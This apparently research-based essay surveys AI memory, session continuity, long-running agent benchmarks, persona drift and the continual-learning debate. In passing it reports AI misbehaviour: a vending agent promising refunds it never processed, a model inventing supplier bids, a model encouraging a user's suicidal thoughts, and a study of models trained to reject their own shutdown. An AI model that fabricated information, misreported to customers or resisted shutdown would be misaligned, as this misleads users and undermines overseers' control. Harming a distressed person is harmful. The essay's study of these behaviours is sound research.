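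Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem makes this general. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a program into one that simulates it for a set number of steps, then e simulates itself for that many steps. Without this limit, e would simulate itself simulating itself, without end. The theorem doesn't conflict with the counting argument, because it assumes unlimited memory and gives the program its own text, not a running copy of the whole machine.

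Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, build a theory of self-improvement on this theorem. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They conjecture that AI has a similar threshold, and that to keep improving without human help, a system must be able to simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and change itself accordingly. They judge that current language models are below this threshold and have only "quasi-introspection", because the models lack full access to themselves and have limited computational depth.

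Self-simulating programs provably exist, but the threshold is a conjecture within a formal model. Zhang and colleagues say their verdict on current models is an assessment of the architecture and does not follow from Kleene's theorem. They also note that existing self-improving systems soon level off and rely on external tests. That fits their conjecture, but poor feedback would produce the same pattern.

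Giving a model access to a description of itself is also easier than their account of the bare model suggests. The largest Qwen model that Fan and colleagues tested could examine its own weights through a Python session and calculate summaries of them, so it did not need all 27 billion in its context window. Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that a self-description need not be a literal copy of every weight.

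The fixed number of layers is a more specific limit, since a model can't work through a long answer in one pass. If it writes out its steps, it can produce the answer first and then read it. But anyone else can read the same text, so the model has no privileged access to what it learns about itself this way.

A self-model can be useful even if it leaves out nearly everything about the system. The plumber who turns down gas boiler jobs knows nothing about her synapses, and an agent deciding whether to attempt a task or ask for help needs only a rough estimate of its chance of success. Neither the counting argument nor the prediction argument rules out a model making that estimate well. But if the estimate comes from experience on the job, the model will have it in the next session only if the harness has saved it.

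## What persists when a session ends?

Because a deployed model's weights are frozen, anything a session leaves behind has to lie outside the network. "The AI" can mean several things, and they last for different lengths of time:

| What might persist | What normally happens to it |
|---|---|
| Weights | They stay the same for every user until the developer releases a new version. |
| Text of a conversation | The service stores it, but the model sees it again only if the software puts it back in the context window. |
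| Stored files, such as notes or code | They last until a person or an agent changes or deletes them. |
| Running process | It ends with the reply, and a different machine may produce the next one. |
| Stated aim | It lasts as long as the software keeps sending the instruction. |
| Character | Post-training builds it into the weights, and a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) often adds to it. |

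### What current products keep

Chat assistants used to start every conversation with no record of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how that changed in ChatGPT. In April 2024 the company added a list of saved memories, mostly things users asked ChatGPT to store. A year later it added a background process that reads past chats and writes its own summary. The June 2026 version also updates old entries, so a planned trip to Singapore is recorded as a past one once the date has passed. ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved memories, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. BGR reported in 2025 that saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU.

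Claude's memory is on by default for people with individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude saves separate topics during a chat, and on paid plans it can also search old conversations. It leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and it never saves government ID numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic merged the memory of Claude's chat and its office agent, Cowork, but did not include its coding agent, Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. A coding agent's work persists mainly in the project folder it works in.

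Programmers who call a model directly get none of this. Their own software has to supply everything the model should know.

### Why each call starts afresh

A forward pass does not change the weights, so chat products create an appearance of continuity by resending the earlier conversation with each new message, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The keys and values that servers save add no information, because the servers could recompute them from the same text.

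Resending the complete text loses nothing, because the same weights applied to the same words produce the same internal activity, apart from rounding, but anything that never became text is lost. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. Unless the model writes the number somewhere the next call can read, there is no fixed number, and its answers may contradict each other. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency* cites a study in which leading models failed to keep a hidden state from one turn to the next even when told to.

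An agent that runs for days is a long series of such calls. *AhaBench* (2026) includes a simulated vending business that shows how a harness rebuilds the agent for each decision:

1. The harness writes a request that contains a fixed instruction, the current state of the business and up to eight summaries of recent steps.
2. The model replies with an action, such as ordering stock or changing a price.
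3. The simulator carries out the action, and the harness builds a new request from the result.

If the agent makes ten decisions a day, the eight summaries cover less than one day. Being cheated by a supplier in March can affect a decision in June only through the stock and cash the business has left. The agent's aim is also only text in the request. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that such text competes for attention with task instructions, user queries and retrieved documents, so the stated identity can fail to affect the model's output even while it is in the context window.

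### Running a business for a year

*YC-Bench* (2026) defines coherence over a long run as staying aligned with a goal, retaining crucial facts and avoiding repetitive or hallucinated behaviour. Early agents did badly by this standard. Anthropic once had an older version of Claude run a real vending machine in its office. Claude promised refunds it never processed and told customers it would meet them in a blue blazer and a red tie, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. A newspaper later gave an agent $1,000 to run a kiosk, and the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

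Researchers now use simulations, which they can repeat. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, Futurism reported. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which also reports that the model invented supplier bids.

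Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. Opus 5's balance is less than a fifth of that, but the two figures may not be comparable because TechRepublic describes its run as competitive. A low balance is also weak evidence of incoherence, since an agent can follow a poor strategy consistently all year. AhaBench therefore compares earnings in the first 90 days with earnings in the last 90, which would reveal an agent that starts well and then loses track. *MerchantBench* (2026), which ran eight models in two harnesses for 365 simulated days, varies demand for products during the year. If demand stayed the same, an agent could choose well in January and score highly without remembering anything.

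### Repeated changes to the same code

Programming tasks test more directly how well an agent can work with its own past decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then in later stages extends it to support other languages, more complex search patterns and automatic fixes. The agent starts each new stage with the files it wrote earlier but without the conversation in which it wrote them.

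To pass a stage, the code must pass every hidden test for that stage and all earlier ones. No agent completed a whole problem, and GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of stages. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard with newer models, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3%, or 32 stages to GPT-5.5's 29. These scores are low partly because one early mistake can fail every later stage. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the tests of explicitly required features in 74% of stages, so agents usually build the main features and miss cases that the specification only implies.

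The code also became harder to maintain. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a weight, equal to the number of separate paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. If a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 160, and four small ones that weigh 20 each, its erosion is 160/240, or 67%. If the agent then adds the next feature to the big function, and it grows to 24 paths and 144 lines, its weight rises to 288 and erosion rises to 78%.

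Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant code rose in 75.5%. Agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 Python projects. Asking for clean code made the first version better but didn't slow the decline. Since every agent lost its conversation between stages, the experiment can't separate the effect of missing memory on the decline from that of poor design habits. A run in which the agent also kept notes on its design decisions would help.

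### Drift of character

Character can change even within a session. In 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They proposed that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). A 500-token prompt makes up 25% of a 2,000-token context but only 0.25% of a 200,000-token one.

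Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested a similar effect in 57 real coding sessions. They copied the context at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. A typical change was from disclaiming any preference to choosing Python.

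Length alone can't explain the drift, because the filler was just as long. The drift also appeared early and didn't grow steadily, and compaction didn't reliably remove it. Unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the model's own, so the model was probably picking up the general manner of working conversations. One short exchange restating the expected behaviour restored it in nearly all the models tested. The practical harm was modest. In plain chat, some models broke formatting rules and wrote longer answers, but when they continued the same task, the real session helped them use tools correctly.

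Other conversations carry more serious risks because they can move a model away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. The researchers subtracted the average activity for these roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. Coding and practical questions kept the models close to that character, while emotional disclosures and requests for the models to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within its normal range along this direction reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable.

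The two studies seem to disagree about coding, but Lu and colleagues measured models during tasks, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the tasks with personal questions.

### Is the missing continuity a structural fault?

*Bridging the Gap* (Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi, December 2025) argues that present AI systems lack seven capacities found in brains and that scaling alone cannot supply them. Three of these concern continuity, namely turning a short interaction into lasting learning, repairing internal representations as they degrade, and revising goals while running. The paper bases its claim that such faults are "structural rather than incremental" on comparison with neuroscience, not experiments.

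The claim about learning is correct for the bare model. The claim about damage is harder to defend, because frozen weights don't degrade with use. Stored text does become outdated, such as a note that lists the user's location as Singapore after they have left, but software can correct it. An agent can also revise its plan in a file and follow the new version in the next call, although its overall aim normally comes from a user or developer.

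Agents that keep files therefore disprove the claim that present systems carry nothing forward, but part of the problem remains. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) calls such memory retrieval rather than retention, because notes return as text in the prompt with no principled way of choosing them. In SlopCodeBench, for example, agents had all their earlier code but no record of why they had written it that way. A note giving the reason would survive as easily as the code, so its absence comes from the test's design and the agents' habits, and does not show that the architecture prevents it.

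### Which copy is the self?

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, so it is unclear what a persisting self would be. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's thread of memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with Amazon's shopping cart, which is a real and lasting object for the shopper even though many machines implement it. On Chalmers's view, two open chats with the same model are different entities. Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, considers the persisting interlocutor an illusion.

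Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes character from the thing that has it. People may recognise an unfamiliar reply as typical of Claude, as a listener recognises a guitarist's style, without knowing which model or process produced it. Another model could imitate the style, and the same model could lose it. Loi proposes testing whether people can still recognise Claude's replies when the name and familiar phrases are removed, but has not run the test.

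Training can also change what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on 1,200 questions and answers for each of five meanings of "I". The answers stated what the model was and what would end it, but expressed no wish to continue. They then asked the models to approve or reject changes, including one that would end whatever they had learned to call "I".

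| Trained meaning of "I" | Increase in rejecting its end | Says an identical copy is itself |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 points | 70% |
| This running process | 52 points | 0% |
| The model family | 27 points | 39% |
| The goal | 8 points | 80% |
| The preferences | 24 points | 83% |

Before training, the models identified an identical copy as themselves less than 1% of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights accepted shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% if the replacement was unrelated. The models made these choices in written scenarios, after training on text that specified what counted as an ending. Still, the results show that training on a few thousand sentences can determine which losses a model objects to. According to Hao and Ho, the published rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do not settle what "I" refers to.

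### What a record of its own past would add

The default memories of chat assistants mostly describe the user. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes the user's role, projects, preferences and working style, but not Claude's own mistakes or promises. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) observes that a model has no moral history of its own, while the company that runs it keeps records that outsiders find hard to trace. An assistant that gave one customer bad advice therefore doesn't know this when the next customer asks the same question.

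Commitments are easier to preserve between sessions than lessons from errors. If the harness had listed promised refunds in every request until the agent paid them, Anthropic's shopkeeper would have seen them each time it acted. Preserving lessons from errors takes more record-keeping. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after a few failures, but a new session would have started with the same overconfidence. If a stored record showed that only 14 of the 40 jobs it had rated at 70% succeeded, the next session could start by giving similar jobs a 35% chance.

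Running many copies makes such a record more useful but harder to manage. A thousand copies can each try one job and produce a thousand results in a day, far more than a person could gather. But a promise made in one conversation binds the service to one customer, so a shared store has to record what each customer is owed without revealing it to the others. Entries about ability also go out of date when the developer replaces the model. A new version that inherits its predecessor's 35% may turn down work it could do, so the record has to identify the version it describes, and someone has to test the new one.

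## Who thinks a new kind of system is needed, and how good are their arguments?

A shared record of past jobs can carry lessons from one session to the next, but it doesn't change the underlying model. Several well-known researchers think this repairs the wrong design, and they want to replace the present approach of a frozen Transformer with a harness around it. Their reasons are largely independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Many people on both sides have a stake in the answer, since some of the critics run companies that build alternatives and most of the defenders work for companies that build or serve language models.

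### A world too big for any fixed model

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In October 2026, on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argued for a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and needs constant updating.

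Suppose an agent can store only one number and must predict the price of bread in each town it visits. Bread costs 2 euros in half the towns and 4 in the others. The best fixed prediction is 3, which is always wrong by 1 euro. If the agent instead predicts the last price it paid, it is wrong by at most 2 euros on its first purchase in a town and right from then on. Over 100 purchases in each town, its average error is at most 0.02 euros. Storing a second number would also solve the problem if the agent could tell the two kinds of town apart, but Sutton and Javed think the real world always has more kinds of situation than an agent can store separate predictions for.

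An agent with frozen weights could do just as well by writing the last price in a note and reading it before the next purchase. The hypothesis is a good reason to think that something in the system must keep changing, but that something could be stored text. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed would need evidence that text is a poor place to keep such knowledge. The best such evidence is that agents with notes improved little on new problems that shared a structure with old ones.

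Sutton does not see forgetting as the obstacle. He calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that resets a network's least useful units. The published tests of that algorithm support the slightly different claim that a network can keep learning new tasks. Self-generated replay is better evidence that forgetting can be cured.

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because they think no simulator can match the world. But simulated practice has worked very well in programming and mathematics, where the practice task can be the same as the real one. Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence is a personal judgement, not a measurement on an agreed scale.

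Oak Lab wants to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts. At 4 picojoules a bit, reading a trillion 16-bit weights from memory takes about 64 joules, so 20 watts would allow one forward pass roughly every three seconds, even without learning. The lab would therefore need either hardware that stores weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic or a network that uses only a small fraction of its weights at a time.

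### Do the gaps have a common cause?

The neuroscientists' case is broader. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) draw on a US National Science Foundation workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers. They identify three gaps: AI copes badly with the physical world, learns poorly after training, and wastes energy and data. They call the gaps architectural and think scaling alone is unlikely to close them.

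Deployed models don't improve with experience, have unreliable confidence, break when conditions change, and get worse without anyone noticing. For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's scans does worse at another hospital with different scanners. Zador and colleagues argue that all these problems come from lacking two features, learning at several speeds and a hierarchy that separates fast, safe responses from slow, flexible ones.

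The brain has both features. Its best-known example of learning at different speeds is the fast hippocampus and the slow cortex, and its control of eye movements shows the hierarchy. A reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days and then transfers the corrected setting to the fast circuit. By comparison, Zador and colleagues regard retrieval, long context windows and fine-tuning as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning".

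Engineers have partly fixed some of these failures without removing their supposed common cause, which suggests that the failures don't have a single cause. A standard statistical correction made a coding model's forecasts of its own success much better calibrated, without any new way of learning. Replay let an ordinary Transformer add skills without losing old ones. A harness that blocks dangerous commands before they run is already a fast, fixed layer beneath a slow, flexible one.

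Even Zador and colleagues attribute the energy gap to separate causes, namely hardware that keeps memory apart from processors and networks that use all their weights at every step. IBM's NorthPole chip saved a great deal of energy by storing the weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, although the model it ran still had fixed weights. The three gaps therefore share only a general difference from brains, which is not necessarily why current systems fail.

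Zador and colleagues make a stronger case about physical work. They point out that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, because a robot has to act in real time on partial information and can't undo its mistakes. But they also describe trained controllers that fly racing drones at champion level and enable robots to walk on natural terrain, so neural networks can learn some physical skills without a new kind of design.

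Zador and colleagues think scaling may well bring further gains, and they present their programme as preparation for whenever the present approach levels off, "in three years or in fifteen". Their near-term goals include memory systems that work at several speeds, which researchers could test as modules within existing frameworks. A Transformer with such a module would meet part of their demand, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call it a new kind of system.

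### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his start-up, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. His best-known argument against language models is about errors. Each token that a model writes might take it outside the set of correct answers. If that happens with probability e at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

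P = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun put this formula on a slide, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. With an error rate of 1% per token, the formula gives a 100-token answer about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer about a 4 in 100,000 chance.

The algebra is right, but it applies only if the error rate is the same at every position, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one, as Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

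Relaxing the independence assumption changes the result. If half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step, the average risk is still 1%, but the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 57%.

The ability to recover from mistakes matters much more. Suppose a system goes wrong with probability e at each step and, once wrong, has a probability r of repairing the mistake at each later step. The chance that it is on the right track settles at r/(r + e). If r is 10% and e is 1%, that is about 91%, however long the task. Miranda proposes testing whether real systems fit a model of this kind better than LeCun's formula.

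An outside checker has a similar effect. If a model gets each step right half the time, and a checker rejects wrong steps and allows ten independent attempts at each one, the chance of failing a step is 1 in 1,024. The model then completes 100 steps 91% of the time. Lean's kernel is a checker of this kind for long proofs.

Without a checker, errors do accumulate. In the rotation tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists of four. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, gives 0.62², or 38%, for lists of eight, but the model scored 29%. The formula was too optimistic for this model, which did not detect its own mistakes and had no checker to catch them.

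The argument is therefore good against long, unchecked work by a model that rarely corrects itself, but poor against language models in general. It also applies to LeCun's alternative, a system that plans by predicting the result of each action, because small errors in those predictions can accumulate over a long plan.

### Planning with a model of the world

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. An agent could then compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the best. LeCun said in a lecture at Brown University that almost none of today's AI agents can predict what their actions will do (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

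For many computer tasks, agents don't need to predict the results of their actions. A coding agent can run a program in a copy of the project, read the error message and try again. This trial and error works when attempts use few resources and the agent can reset. It would be an expensive way to learn to carry glasses, and it is unacceptable when an agent could send money to the wrong person. LeCun's case is strongest for tasks like these, where mistakes can't be undone.

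LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In the 2024 interview, he compared about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of training text with the 10¹⁵ bytes that reach a child's visual cortex in 16,000 waking hours, a ratio of 50 to 1. The *Highlights* notes that the optic nerve may carry only a tenth of the data he assumed, and that much of it is probably redundant. By July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he put the public text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about the same as a four-year-old has seen. These later figures no longer show that text is scarce, only that children learn from a different kind of data. People who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so visual data can't be essential to either.

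LeCun has another reason for abandoning the current approach. A language model can give a probability for every possible next token, but no one can list every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail, such as the texture of a carpet that the camera has not yet reached, is unpredictable. His method, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the missing part and ignores such details. According to French Tech Journal, he says these models can flag physically impossible events in videos. That is evidence that they have learned some physics, but it is far from showing that they can plan a day's work.

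For reasoning, LeCun proposes a network that scores how well an answer fits a question, with lower scores for better fits. The system would adjust an internal representation of its answer step by step to minimize the score, and only then turn it into words. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the usual alternative, generating many answers and selecting the best, horribly inefficient. He has a point, as the energy use of agents shows. But his design also depends on scoring answers reliably, and he says the scoring network would closely resemble the reward models that developers already use in training. Outside fields like mathematics, nobody can score answers reliably enough for either design.

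### Is learning to be human-like provably intractable?

Only one of the general arguments comes with a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples of how people behave in different situations. She must find a program of limited length that behaves like a person, and she may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

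The standard of success is very low. If A is the program, s a situation, B the set of possible behaviours and B_s those that a person might show in s, she needs only

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

The fraction is what guessing would achieve, and ε is a small improvement that must not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours suit each situation, guessing is right 1% of the time, and with an ε of 0.001 a score of 1.1% would count as success. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless prove her task intractable, meaning that the resources it needs become astronomical as situations grow more complex. The proof has four steps:

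1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can sample strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
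4. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. If it beats guessing, the first case holds, and otherwise the second. The fast method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts step 2.

This proof relies on NP-hardness, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

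Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 3. The labelled strings are not human behaviour. A method could learn from human data and still fail on these strings, so there is no contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that learns from every kind of data a computer can generate efficiently, and theorists already knew that no such method exists.

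Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". Every step still holds, yet networks have learned to label those photographs. The same proof would even show that no system can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect samples do make Dr Ingenia's task easier, but allowing the data to be anything at all makes it harder, so the result is not a lower bound.

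The argument might be repaired by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure, so human behaviour might include examples of functions that no system can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and that learning may be easier if the data includes the written steps. Experiments by Pruthi and colleagues support this, since networks that saw each intermediate result learned sequences of functions that other networks could not.

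Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning to be human-like is tractable. Nobody has defined human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove that it is or isn't. Even if the intractability theorem were sound, it would matter less than it seems, because a system can prove theorems or write software without behaving like a person.

### The case for continuing

Supporters of the present approach mostly accept that models learn poorly on the job, but think this matters less than critics suppose. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their reasoning. Models may be a million times less efficient than people at learning from examples, but developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A model's ability to learn within a session is what matters, and it has been improving. If new employees need six months to become useful,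 a long enough context window could hold six months of experience.

Such a window would have to be very long. Zeke Hausfather's coding agents read or wrote about 130 million new tokens in eight weeks, not counting text they reread. At that rate, six months would take roughly 400 million tokens, around 200 times the largest windows of about 2 million. An agent would therefore still have to summarise most of its experience, and the quality of its notes would still matter.

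Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Both remarks appear in *Teaching AI to learn*, from the newsletter Transformer. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei doubted that continual learning was needed at all and suggested that leaving it out might be a way to keep AI systems safe.

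Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning distracts researchers. Transformer quotes him as saying that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The banking experiment somewhat supports his view, since the stronger model gained more from its notes.

Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that scaling would still have to produce three abilities for a system to learn like a person: collecting its own training data from new experiences, working out what problem it is facing, and learning new lessons without overwriting old ones. In current training, people do the first two.

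The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that a task must be easy to repeat as well as to check. Developers can give a thousand copies of an agent the same software project, but they can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Building imitation websites for the agents to use instead takes a lot of labour. Patel gives this as one reason why models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary software than to write code. The need for repeatable tasks also limits what scaling can achieve, since much of what an employee learns comes from events that happen once.

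### What could make progress stall?

In September 2026, Patel asked three people who build or train language models what technical reason could best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, considered the possibility that AI will master every benchmark and training environment but never do as well in real situations. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some general skills. He had been more worried in an earlier post, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). There he compared companies that pay experts billions of dollars to write examples with the makers of expert systems in earlier decades, who paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules.

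John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to bottlenecks. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive if its judgement is poor or it can't check its own work. Each new model fixes some weaknesses, and users then run into the remaining ones. It is hard to predict how many such rounds remain.

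Only Charlie O'Neill of Baseten suggested that the design itself may be the problem. He asked how far a Transformer trained with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the distance is large, a million automated researchers might keep improving the current method without finding the better one. Nobody knows the distance, so he described a risk without estimating how likely it is.

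### Positions in between

Patel thinks that today's models lack something essential but that researchers will find it. His 2025 essay describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that it was easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each such task in each laboratory.

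Patel also argues that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, companies would have little reason to pay suppliers to teach them spreadsheets in advance, as they do now. This argument is weaker than it looks, because teaching a common skill once can be cheaper than having every copy learn it. Patel accepts this for using web browsers, but not for skills specific to one company. He expects continual learning to improve in stages, as in-context learning did after GPT-3, and to reach human level only after another five to ten years.

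Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, names continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the missing pieces. He still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area, by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid progress, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They think how fast people and organisations adapt will matter more than capability. On their view, a new kind of system would not by itself bring rapid change.

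### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of these researchers have made predictions specific enough to check against events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast or claim | Source | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, March 2024: systems that plan their answers will look "extremely different" from token-by-token models | Lex Fridman Podcast | Wrong so far. Reasoning models plan by writing ordinary tokens. |
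| Amodei, August 2025: continual learning is not as hard as it seems | Transformer | No clear support yet. The leading models still run on frozen weights. |
| Douglas: continual learning will be solved satisfactorily in 2026 | Transformer | Not met, unless better notes count. |
| Patel, December 2025: companies will probably release something in 2026 that they call continual learning | Patel | Partly met. Memory features improved, but they store text. |
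| Hassabis, December 2025: AGI may be five to ten years away | Tom's Guide | Open. He has since moved the date forward to 2028 or 2029. |
| LeCun, July 2026: language models have hit a wall | French Tech Journal | Wrong for mathematics and puzzles, open for physical work. |

Douglas's forecast is hard to judge because "satisfying" is undefined. He was wrong by the ordinary meaning of continual learning. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the second half of 2026, describes continual learning as "entirely explicit", with harnesses inserting text files into an agent's context. Research on updating weights advanced during the year, but mostly with small models and short sequences of tasks.

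The claim of a wall has held up less well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 both came within five months of LeCun's talk. LeCun could fairly reply that neither result involves the physical world. But in 2024 he also said that language models "can't really reason", and that claim is no longer defensible for systems that write out their steps.

Critics have mostly been wrong about tasks where a system can check its work and try again, while optimists have been wrong about learning from one-off experiences. This division fits the arguments better than either side's general claims do, but it rests on a few forecasts, several of them vague.

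LeCun's remaining predictions will be harder to test. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 as ruling out human-level AI from "just scaling up" language models. Current systems already combine scaling with reinforcement learning, tools and, in GPT-6 Astra, a looped design, so both sides could claim credit if such a system succeeded. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but some researchers already believe this about the path he rejects.
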